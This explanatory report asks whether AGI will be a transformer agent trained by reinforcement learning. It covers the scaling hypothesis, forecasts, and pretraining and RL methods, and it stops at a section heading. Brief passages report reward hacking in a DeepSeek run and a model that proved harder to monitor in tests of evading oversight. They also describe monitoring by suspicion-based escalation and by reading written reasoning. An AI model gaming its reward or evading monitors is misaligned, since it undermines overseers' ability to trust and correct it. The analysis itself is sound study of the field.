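# Will AGI be a reinforcement learning agent built on a large transformer?

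## What is the claim about AGI's design?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The early definitions list abilities but don't specify the kind of machine. Many forecasters and AI laboratories now expect AGI to be a very large neural network of the type behind today's chatbots, which first learns to predict human writing and then learns, by trial and reward, to carry out long tasks on its own. This report calls such a system a "transformer agent".

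### How the parts fit together

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a document. Each position in the sequence draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. In "the server refused the request because it was full", attention lets the position holding "it" use information from "server".

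Pretraining comes first and produces a base model. The model predicts each next piece of a very large body of mostly human-made data, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct pieces more likely. Predicting words well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). He added that once a machine has mastered language, people can ask an open-ended range of things of it.

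In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by attempting tasks. A score called the reward measures how well each attempt went, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. An agent is a system that acts over many steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, which in this design is the model itself.

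Suppose a calendar app shows every meeting an hour late after the clocks change, and its owner asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, passes the model the request and a list of tools for searching the code, opening and editing files, and running the tests. The model still outputs text, but some of that text is commands. The scaffold runs each command and adds the result to the model's input. The model searches for the code that handles time zones, opens the file and finds a line that adds a fixed number of hours. It writes a small test that reproduces the fault, changes the line and runs all the tests. Two old tests now fail because another part of the app had been compensating for the error. The model corrects that part too, runs the tests again and reports back.

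None of this changed the weights. The next morning the model has no trace of the episode, unless the scaffold saved a note.

In training, the model repeats this kind of episode many times, and each attempt is scored at the end. Suppose it makes eight attempts, called rollouts, at fixing one bug, and three of the repairs pass a set of hidden tests. Those three get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices in the three successes more likely. A reward that an automatic check can compute is called a verifiable reward. Any of the attempts succeed only because the model was pretrained. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and fail every time, so it would have nothing to learn from.

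The scaffold makes it harder to say what "the AI" is. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that modern systems come with instructions, tools and sometimes the ability to call other AI systems, and they would test the whole system. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Three versions of the claim

Two people who agree that AGI will be a transformer agent may be agreeing to quite different things.

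| Version | What it amounts to | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | The first AGI will contain a large pretrained transformer trained by RL. | The first AGI runs on another kind of network, or skips pretraining, or skips RL. |
| Middle | Known methods plus ordinary engineering will suffice, with perhaps a few innovations. | AGI turns out to need several separate breakthroughs, or a single one as large as the transformer. |
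| Strong | More scale alone will do: more computing power, more data, more training of the present kind. | Scaling levels off short of AGI, and closing the gap takes a new method of any size. |

Under the weak version, an AGI could also have other components, such as a separate memory or a world model (an internal model that predicts how an environment will change). But the transformer it contains should do a good part of the thinking. If the transformer only turned another system's conclusions into English, the weak version would be literally true but uninteresting. The weak version would be false if the first AGI had some different design, even if transformer agents did the research that led to it.

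Someone can easily accept the weak version and reject the strong one. They might believe that a model with fixed weights can't learn a job over several months, however large it is, and that researchers will first have to invent a way for it to update its weights as it works. If researchers then add that invention to a pretrained transformer trained by RL, the weak version will be true and the strong version false.

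The strong version implies the middle one, since if scale alone is enough then scale plus engineering is enough. But the middle version does not strictly imply the weak one, which is about what will reach AGI first rather than what would be sufficient. A person could think that transformer agents would reach AGI by 2035 and that something else will reach it by 2032. People who believe the middle version still tend to believe the weak one, for practical reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the present approach has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital over any rival, and that there is less incentive to fund alternatives while it keeps delivering progress.

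The middle and strong versions also depend on when the prediction was made, because "known methods" has to mean the methods known at that time. For a prediction made now, that means the methods known in late 2026. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) includes among its landmark discoveries the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Someone who predicted in 2023 that bigger chatbots would be enough cannot count the gains from the 2024 discovery as support for that prediction.

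### Breakthroughs and engineering improvements

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a breakthrough. The useful definition is a new idea without which more computing power, data and engineering would not be enough to reach AGI. An engineering improvement achieves the same result sooner or at lower cost. For example, a better collection of software bugs for a model to practice fixing during RL is an engineering improvement, because a cruder collection and a larger budget would presumably have worked too. The distinction depends partly on money. An idea that made training a million times cheaper would in practice be a breakthrough, because nobody could have afforded the training without it.

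Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use a finer scale to sort the weaknesses of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, by the size of the advance needed to fix each one. The smallest advances come from "business-as-usual" research and engineering. "Standard breakthroughs" are larger, about the size of the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" are the largest, about the size of the pretrained transformer.

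GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while humans averaged 88.9%. Given this improvement, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary work to close the remaining gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory, since a model with frozen weights retains nothing from one session to the next. Khoja and Hiscott thought solving this would take a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. Their view fits the middle version of the claim, read generously, but not the strong version.

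Their sorting also relies heavily on judgement, because calling a gap an engineering problem before it has closed is a prediction. On a test of intuitive physics, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance. That result is nearly as weak as the one for memory, yet Khoja and Hiscott classed the gap as ordinary engineering, reasoning that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They note that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to AGI, has argued that this ability may require more fundamental advances.

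### Which AGI?

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If Brockman is right, the weak version is close to settled, because GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer". Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified as AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Other researchers whom Musser interviewed think today's systems still fall short.

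The answer can depend heavily on how AGI is defined, as two current definitions show. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it in cognitive terms, as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, measures them with adapted versions of human tests, and weights each at 10%. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

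The two definitions differ most clearly on memory. Under the economic definition, only the work counts, so an agent with fixed weights that kept good notes in files and read them back every morning could qualify if it did most jobs better than people. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such arrangements as "capability contortions", in which a strong ability covers for a missing one, such as feeding the model a huge input in place of a memory. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would still suffer from a form of amnesia. So if scaffolds and notes are good enough for most work but never amount to real long-term memory, the middle version could be true of economic AGI and false of cognitive AGI.

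People who favour cognitive tests disagree about how much credit the scaffold deserves. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools as part of the system. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects that the later GPT-5.4 in a good scaffold would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability.

The economic definition is in some ways harder to meet than the cognitive one, because a well-educated adult cannot do most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude specialised professional know-how and motor skills from the cognitive definition, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The economic definition covers the work of surgeons, tax lawyers and chip designers, but its wording leaves unclear whether plumbing counts. If it does, a transformer agent would also need a capable robot body.

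The definitions also differ on agency. The economic definition includes the agent half of the claim by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a brilliant system that only answered questions would not qualify. *A Definition of AGI* has no such requirement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how definitions decide disputes about AGI, criticises this kind of definition for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If it is, a model could in principle qualify as AGI with little or no training to act.

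Some researchers reject the economic definition as a measure of intelligence. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, objects that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any task, which hides how poorly the system generalises. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) restates François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills and handles problems it was neither designed nor trained for. A transformer agent trained with RL on thousands of kinds of office task might do all of them well and still fail by that standard.

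Even people who use the same definition of AGI can disagree about whether a model meets it. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among many who disagreed.

### Dates and safety plans

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually assume a particular design. Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% on the cognitive definition by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. His numbers depend on the sorting described above, in which AGI needs one standard breakthrough and the rest is engineering. Astral Codex Ten considers the opposite assumption, that AGI needs a discovery as big as the transformer. A rough rule for such waits is to expect as much time again as has already passed. The transformer was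 nine years old in 2026, so the middle estimate for its successor is 2035, years later than Khoja's date for AGI, with about a one in four chance of its arriving within three years.

Plans for making AI safe depend even more on the design. Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach, list as their first assumption that the current paradigm will continue. They define that paradigm broadly, as relying on learning and search, scaling up computing power and data, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. The definition doesn't mention transformers, so it would arguably still cover a successor network trained at scale. Under this assumption, learning shapes what a system does, so its developers need an accurate signal of whether each action is good or bad, even after the system has become more capable than its overseers. Producing that signal takes a lot of resources,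 so they propose less demanding monitors that watch everything and pass only the most suspicious cases on for full review.

Shah and colleagues identify two ways their assumption could fail. First, progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, which would make much of their research irrelevant but also remove much of the danger. Second, a new paradigm could replace the present one. Many of their plans would then no longer be appropriate, and they would have to rethink their approach completely.

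One safety method in use today depends on how a model is designed. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters, including Fried, that extending this kind of monitoring was one possible remedy. Developers could not use this method on a model that reasoned in some form other than words.

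## Which theories of AI progress predict this design?

Between 2020 and 2022, several writers described something close to a transformer agent, before anyone had built one that worked well. Some started from a theory about where intelligence comes from, and others from a theory about what companies would try first. The difference matters because a company can try a design first, and spend heavily on it, without it ever reaching AGI.

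### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It had learned only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet given a few examples in its input, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic with no further training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern (2020) took this as support for the old and unpopular idea that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied to varied experience at enormous scale.

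The argument starts from a regularity. A language model's loss measures how far its predictions miss, and for models like GPT-3 the loss fell smoothly as OpenAI spent more computing power on training. The curve was roughly

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days. (One of these is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.) GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which puts its loss at 1.73. A thousand times more would bring the loss to 1.24. Put another way, each tenfold increase in computing power takes about 10% off. Gwern had suspected that the curve would start to bend by about 100 billion weights, and it hadn't.

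Gwern argued that a falling loss matters because a model eventually runs out of trivia to learn. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People get to about 0.7. As a model approaches the human level, its remaining errors are rare and difficult. Always giving a woman called Janelle the right pronoun, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone in the story died ten sentences ago lowers it by even less. So a model that closed the gap with people would have to understand causes, motives and arguments, because it would already have learned everything easier.

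Similar reasoning explains why size and variety should matter. Small networks trained on little data tend to memorise answers instead of learning general methods. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add, but the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so at some point storing the method of addition takes less space than storing the answers. Gwern drew the "strong scaling hypothesis" from this reasoning. It holds that once researchers have a network design that can use ever more computing power, they can simply train larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He contrasted this with a "weak" scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each of the brain's main functions, such as exploration or long-term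 memory, and can then scale each one.

So far this theory covers only pretraining. The agent half of the design comes from imitation and RL. Text is full of people who make plans and pursue goals, so a model that predicts text well learns to imitate agents, and it can act as one when prompted and connected to tools. The model is then trained with RL. Gwern borrowed LeCun's image, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting and RL is the cherry.

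In 2020, Gwern wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race that made "ludicrously farfetched schemes" routine. Gwern's example was a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics, and used as the backbone of an RL agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks at once, including coding. In October 2025, Gwern added, "Roughly, yes." That seems fair as an approximation. Companies did train large transformers on text, images and video, and then used RL to train them on many tasks. But Gwern had in mind an agent like MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search ahead before each move. Today's agents mostly plan by reasoning in words instead.

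The theory doesn't require a transformer. Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage was mainly efficiency. Recurrent networks are an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary. Gwern was wrong about how people would react. He wrote that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to bet on scale, and that DeepMind would go on reconstructing the brain piece by piece for another decade or two. Five years later, Shah and colleagues made scaled-up learning the starting assumption of Google DeepMind's safety plan.

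Gwern had doubts about the theory's central step. It is hard to dispute that perfect prediction would take intelligence, but reaching it might take more text than exists, or networks far larger than anyone could build. Gwern extrapolated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would still predict text less well than people do. GPT-3 was persuasive because it showed large gains at an affordable price. That is good evidence about the next few increases in scale, but much weaker evidence about whether scaling can reach perfect prediction.

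Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, used the theory to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. To these he added "unhobbling", the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent. The agent in his forecast comes entirely from unhobbling, which has no comparable growth trend and depends on engineers finding the right improvements.

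### What the Bitter Lesson leaves open

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew a related conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Shah and colleagues cite as evidence. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" have won by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, specialists spent years building their knowledge of the problem into their programs, but methods based on learning and search did better once computers were fast enough.

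This is good evidence against designs such as hand-written rules or a giant database of facts, which look much less likely to produce AGI than they did in 1985. It is weaker evidence for the transformer agent. Even if Sutton is right that the best solution to a problem will be a general method that uses a lot of computation, any particular general method may not solve it, however much computation it gets.

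Plain feedforward networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, are about as general as a method can be, but to get from them to GPT-3, researchers had to find attention as well as buy more computers. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but its engineers programmed the tree search themselves instead of waiting for the network to discover it. Gwern points out that plain networks do surprisingly well on many tasks at large scale, so the methods may differ mostly in how much compute they need. But if the wrong general method needs a million times more compute, nobody will get to AGI with it.

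The best general method can also change with scale. In computer vision, transformers have fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks, the earlier standard, whose design assumes that nearby pixels belong together. As Shah and colleagues note, transformers pulled ahead only when researchers pretrained them on far more than the one million images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, so a comparison on ImageNet alone would have favored convolutional networks. Some rival to the transformer that looks mediocre at today's scale could likewise pull ahead at a larger one.

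Sutton does not consider language models a clear example of his "bitter lesson". In a 2025 interview, he said that they use massive computation but also rely heavily on human knowledge, which his essay warned about.

### The path of least innovation

Another kind of theory is based on AI companies' tendency to push existing methods as far as they will go before looking for new ones. If existing methods are enough for AGI, the first AGI will be a fairly simple extension of existing systems. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this possibility "prosaic" AI, meaning AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He argued that safety researchers should prepare for it because it might come soon and they could already study the methods involved. His argument did not depend on prosaic AI being the most likely outcome. The theory as a whole depends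 heavily on the assumption that existing methods are enough.

Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, described what such an extension of GPT-3 might look like. Suppose the agent's goal is to get as many paperclips as possible. A program asks the language model to list actions the agent could take next, then to predict the result of each and how many paperclips the agent would end up with. The program repeats this over long chains of imagined actions using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that samples many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It then picks the action with the best expected result. The model breaks that action into smaller steps and turns them into code, shell commands or keystrokes. The agent's memory is a piece of text, which the model summarises and prunes as it fills up.

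The shell commands, sub-goals and text memory are familiar from today's scaffolds, but the search is not. Gao included no RL training, though a footnote allowed that some fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) might help. All the skill at acting was supposed to come from the search and what the language model already knew. In the agents that companies later built, RL provides much of the skill that Gao expected from search. Gao acknowledged that the weakest assumption was that bigger models would be much better at predicting events in the world, and called the proposal a thought experiment with a "non-negligible chance of working".

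Proposals like this had a problem, because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it outputs. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers before each output, however hard the question, while a person can spend longer on a hard problem. Some critics thought this permanently limited how well a transformer could deliberate. Letting the model write down intermediate steps and read them back gets around the limit, because a hard question can then get more passes through the network than an easy one. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a forum essay from 2022, called this "a fundamental difference in kind" and suggested that no other breakthroughs might be needed. The reasoning models of 2024 showed that the essay was right about the limit, but they didn't settle whether other breakthroughs are needed.

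Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, gave the fullest recipe, which she called "human feedback on diverse tasks". (She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that sets off an explosion in scientific and technological research, a somewhat different threshold from AGI.) In this recipe, an AI company gives a neural network a picture of a computer screen as input and lets it output keystrokes. The company first trains the network to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at the computer. Finally, it uses RL on a wide range of tasks, such as mathematics puzzles, games, software and business advice. People judge the results, or use an automatic score where one exists.

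To argue that this needed "very little innovation", Cotra mostly listed methods that developers had already used. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by prediction. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, first by imitation and then by RL. Developers had also used human feedback to teach models to follow instructions, and automatic rewards to train game-playing programs. By her account, only the variety and difficulty of the tasks, the scale and quality of the data, and the size and architecture of the network would need to change. She thought a team with a suitable untrained network and enough money could potentially start right away.

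Cotra's description of what companies would build has proved very accurate. Automatic checks do more of the scoring than the name "human feedback" suggests, but she had allowed for them. However, she assumed that the recipe would scale to AI that can advance science by itself, and said she would not defend that assumption in that piece. She also said the method might not work at all. Her main expectation was slower progress than in this scenario, with more specialised models dividing up the work and systems learning largely from years of use. So the accuracy of her description adds little to the case that the recipe is sufficient. A milder expectation, that the recipe will be sufficient after a few more fundamental innovations, is the middle version of the claim rather than the strong one.

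### A forecast with dates

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. In its 2024 entry, large transformers still react more than they think. Developers let them write notes to themselves, but the output wanders off topic and into gibberish. In 2025 developers lose interest in bigger models and compete to make models run for longer before they answer. They also make a giant pretrained transformer one component of a larger system and train the whole system by RL "to get good at tasks in a sort of agentic way". They practise this on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. By 2026 the same technique has produced assistants that do serious paid work.

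Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the forecast with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that research on the game-playing RL agents of the 2010s would merge with research on language models. But he had expected language models to learn to act by playing games, and developers instead trained them in environments full of mathematics, coding and web research problems. He told Collier that he should have thought more about the economics. Most video games are visual, so a model has to process an enormous number of images to play one, and few customers would pay for the result.

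He also wrongly expected no substantially bigger models in 2024, and he predicted a flood of AI propaganda that mostly failed to appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, three years ahead of his schedule. He had expected that milestone to open the way to working agents, but it came early and the agents did not follow from it. He was right about the ingredients and roughly right about the dates, but wrong about how one ingredient led to another.

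A single good forecast could be luck, and Kokotajlo says he did get lucky with the exact years. In 2021 he invited critics to show him a forecast of their own from that year that was just as detailed and more accurate. The challenge was reasonable because people seldom write down a full story of the future that others can check. His method also counts in his favor. At each stage he asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology already available, which applies the path of least innovation to forecasting. This worked for about five years, but it would be least reliable when the next step wasn't obvious to anyone.

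### The incumbent's advantage

Shah and colleagues add an argument based on competition. They make three claims against the current paradigm stalling and three against another paradigm replacing it.

They make three claims about whether AI progress will stall, each less certain than the last. They consider it strongly supported that past gains came from more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and the amount a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They then argue that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at the same pace until 2030. The study they rely on most looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes, and found room for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The financial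 incentive to automate work is also huge, since wages make up more than half of world output. Finally, they claim that increasing these inputs will continue to produce meaningful gains in ability, mainly because it has done so in the past. They would be surprised if this relationship broke down now, but they accept that it could.

Shah and colleagues argue that a new approach could not easily overcome the current one's head start. Companies have built data centres for the present methods and could not use them as efficiently for a different one. Courses train people in the skills these companies want, and Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. A company that switched would risk losing the benefit of these investments in exchange for research that takes longer to yield returns. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper alternative becomes more valuable as training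 runs cost more, but they still expect the current approach to win most of the investment. They also know of no alternative, mature or new, that comes close to competing, though they concede that this isn't decisive because science has had many sudden changes of paradigm.

None of the six claims is that the paradigm reaches AGI. The closest is that scaling will keep producing meaningful gains, but that can be true every year while one ability necessary for AGI doesn't improve. GPT-5, for instance, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 overall on the cognitive definition of AGI, but no higher on long-term memory.

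The claims about competition do even less to show that AGI will have this design, because they would hold even if transformer agents couldn't reach AGI. Companies would still own the data centres, employ the trained staff and prefer quick returns. The head start this gives transformer agents would then delay AGI by keeping money and talent away from whatever approach does work.

Shah and colleagues get closer with a separate argument that AI will not stop at human level. AI already beats the best people at some tasks, such as Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and AI systems are becoming more general. The researchers also found no principled reason why progress should end at parity with the most capable people. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks human ability is a natural limit. It is a weaker reply to a critic who thinks the present design will fall short of people in some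 particular respect, because that critic never claimed there was such a limit.

On this argument, the leading AI systems of 2030 will probably come from learning on a very large scale. They will probably use transformers too, though this is less certain and depends mainly on the money already spent on them. Extending the forecast to AGI requires a further assumption, that the gains will eventually cover every ability that matters. The scaling hypothesis gives a reason to believe this, but the incumbent's advantage does not.

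### Reward is enough

Sutton also contributed to a theory that starts from the RL half of the design. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that the abilities people call intelligence can all arise from the single objective of maximising reward in a rich environment. To do well, for example, a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its stores and allow for the seasons. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, movement or memory, because each one helps it to eat. They conjectured that a powerful enough RL agent in a complex enough environment would develop general intelligence in the same way.

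"Reward is Enough" strongly predicts that AGI will be a reinforcement learning agent. It doesn't predict a transformer, since it leaves the agent's internal design open, and it doesn't require pretraining on human data. Its weakness is that learning from reward alone could work in principle but take too much experience to be practical. Evolution gave squirrels a great deal before any individual squirrel started to learn, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent starting from nothing would need.

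Later developments fit the theory only partly. RL did become a main part of how the leading systems are trained, but it is applied to a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The success of transformer agents therefore hardly tests the bolder claim that reward could have produced all of their abilities.

### Theories that predict something else

Three other theories suggest a design other than the transformer agent. Some researchers think that AGI needs many separate insights. The best-known is the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has listed breakthroughs still to come. The "weak" scaling hypothesis that Gwern attributed to DeepMind also fits this view.

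Others think AI is missing one learning algorithm. A person can read a single good explanation of an unfamiliar idea and still use it years later, whereas a transformer needs many examples of the idea in training before its weights represent it well. They think the brain learns more efficiently, perhaps by building models of what causes its observations and testing them against each other, and that an AI that did the same would overtake transformers. Such an algorithm could be simple, general and able to use large amounts of computing power, so they can fully accept the Bitter Lesson.

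A third group, which includes Silver and Sutton, wants agents to learn mainly from their own experience, because an AI trained on human data mostly learns what people already know. Their best precedent comes from Go, where DeepMind's first champion program learned from human games, but later versions reached superhuman strength purely by playing against themselves, as Shah and colleagues recount.

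| Theory | Large transformer? | Pretraining on human data? | RL? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling hypothesis | Likely, but any network that scales well would do | Yes, the main source of ability | Yes, as a last stage |
| Path of least innovation | Yes, because companies already use it | Yes | Yes |
| Incumbent's advantage | Probably, because of past investment | Probably | Probably |
| Reward is enough | No view | Optional | Yes, the main source of ability |
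| Many separate insights | One component at most | Useful for language | One component among several |
| One missing learning algorithm | No, or only in a minor role | Much less of it | Possibly |
| Experience without human data | No view | Little or none | Yes, from the start |

### Does the record favour one theory?

The path of least innovation has predicted the design best. Its supporters named all three ingredients and the order in which developers would use them, and Kokotajlo's dates were close. The scaling hypothesis also did well, but its predictions were vaguer.

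This should still change a neutral observer's view only modestly. Suppose that in 2021 a believer in least innovation would have put 60% on transformer agents leading the field by 2026, and a believer in many separate insights would have put 30% on it. Seeing it happen then doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio can't be very large, because someone who thinks AGI needs four more insights can also expect transformer agents to lead the field until those insights arrive.

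Companies also choose what they build, and Gwern described OpenAI in 2020 as making a startup's bet that the scaling hypothesis was true. When a company builds a system because it believes a theory, how well the system works is better evidence about the theory than the fact that it was built, which mostly reflects the company's beliefs. Some people expected the loss curve to flatten just after GPT-3, or a fixed number of layers to prevent long deliberation, and neither happened. The results count most against the view that researchers would have to reconstruct the brain's functions one at a time, because a single network learned language, planning and tool use from pretraining and RL together.

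The evidence also counts somewhat against the strictest form of the scaling hypothesis. In 2020 one could have hoped that planning and agency would appear in a large enough text predictor without further help. Models did learn a good deal about acting from text alone, but companies got dependable agents only after adding long written reasoning and a lot of RL. Gwern's predicted design already included an RL agent, so Gwern deserves credit for that part, unlike anyone who expected prediction alone to be enough.

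Of the abilities still missing, lasting memory would best distinguish the theories. If the strong scaling hypothesis is right, larger models with more varied training should acquire it or stop needing it, much as GPT-3 learned to pick up tasks from a few examples without being designed to. If the path of least innovation is right, engineers working mostly on something else should find a modest addition to existing methods that provides it. If lasting memory instead requires someone to invent a new way of learning, that would count against both theories, even if the resulting system still contained a large transformer.

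## How is a transformer turned into an agent?

Developers first train a transformer to imitate text, then to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. They originally rewarded answers that people preferred, later answers that passed an automatic check, and most recently the completion of long tasks with tools. In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages.

### Learning by imitation

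A transformer reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining reduces the loss, which depends on the probability that the model gave to each correct next token:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as behaviour cloning, because the model learns to write what the people who wrote the text would have written.

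A base model continues text, which often isn't what the user wants. If its input is an exam question, it may write a second exam question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model with the same kind of loss on examples of good responses to requests.

Developers can use the same method on transcripts of agents at work. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers raised the share of agent data from 5.7% of the training tokens in the first stage of fine-tuning to 68.9% in the last. They left the agents' mistakes in the model's input but did not train the model to reproduce them, so that it could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

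Good demonstrations are scarce, as Zhang and colleagues note, and they also tend to be incomplete. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that copies the solutions doesn't learn those habits.

### Rewards from preferences and from checks

In RL from human preferences, people compare two responses to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer, and RL then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, but used another language model as the judge instead of people. The judge compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced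 the lengths so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to prefer long answers.

A reward model only approximates someone's preferences, and RL is good at exploiting its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In one DeepSeek run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage.

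Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, but they work only for tasks whose results can be checked reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a compromise for tasks with no simple check. The model grades attempts against a written list of criteria, and RL trains it both to grade and to do the tasks. This makes RL usable for many more tasks, though the reward again depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

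### The decision problem

Zhang and colleagues describe what changes when a chatbot becomes an agent. For a chatbot, an episode has a single step. The state is the user's request, the action is the whole response, and the reward is one number.

An agent faces a longer problem. Take the calendar app that shows meetings an hour late:

- The state is everything about the app's code and the computer it runs on. The model has seen only part of this.
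- An action is a piece of text or a tool command, such as opening a file. Only commands can change the state.
- The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Designers can add smaller rewards for progress.
- The episode is the whole attempt, from the request to the final report.

RL tries to find weights that maximise the expected total reward,

J = E[Σ γ^t × r_t]

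where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can calculate the best weights directly, so policy-gradient methods sample some episodes and estimate which small change would help. In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE,

change in weights ∝ average of (R − b) × ∇log π(a)

Here R is the reward for an attempt, b is a baseline such as the typical reward, and π(a) is the probability the model gave that attempt. The last factor, ∇log π(a), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The weights move in this direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

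### Comparing attempts with each other

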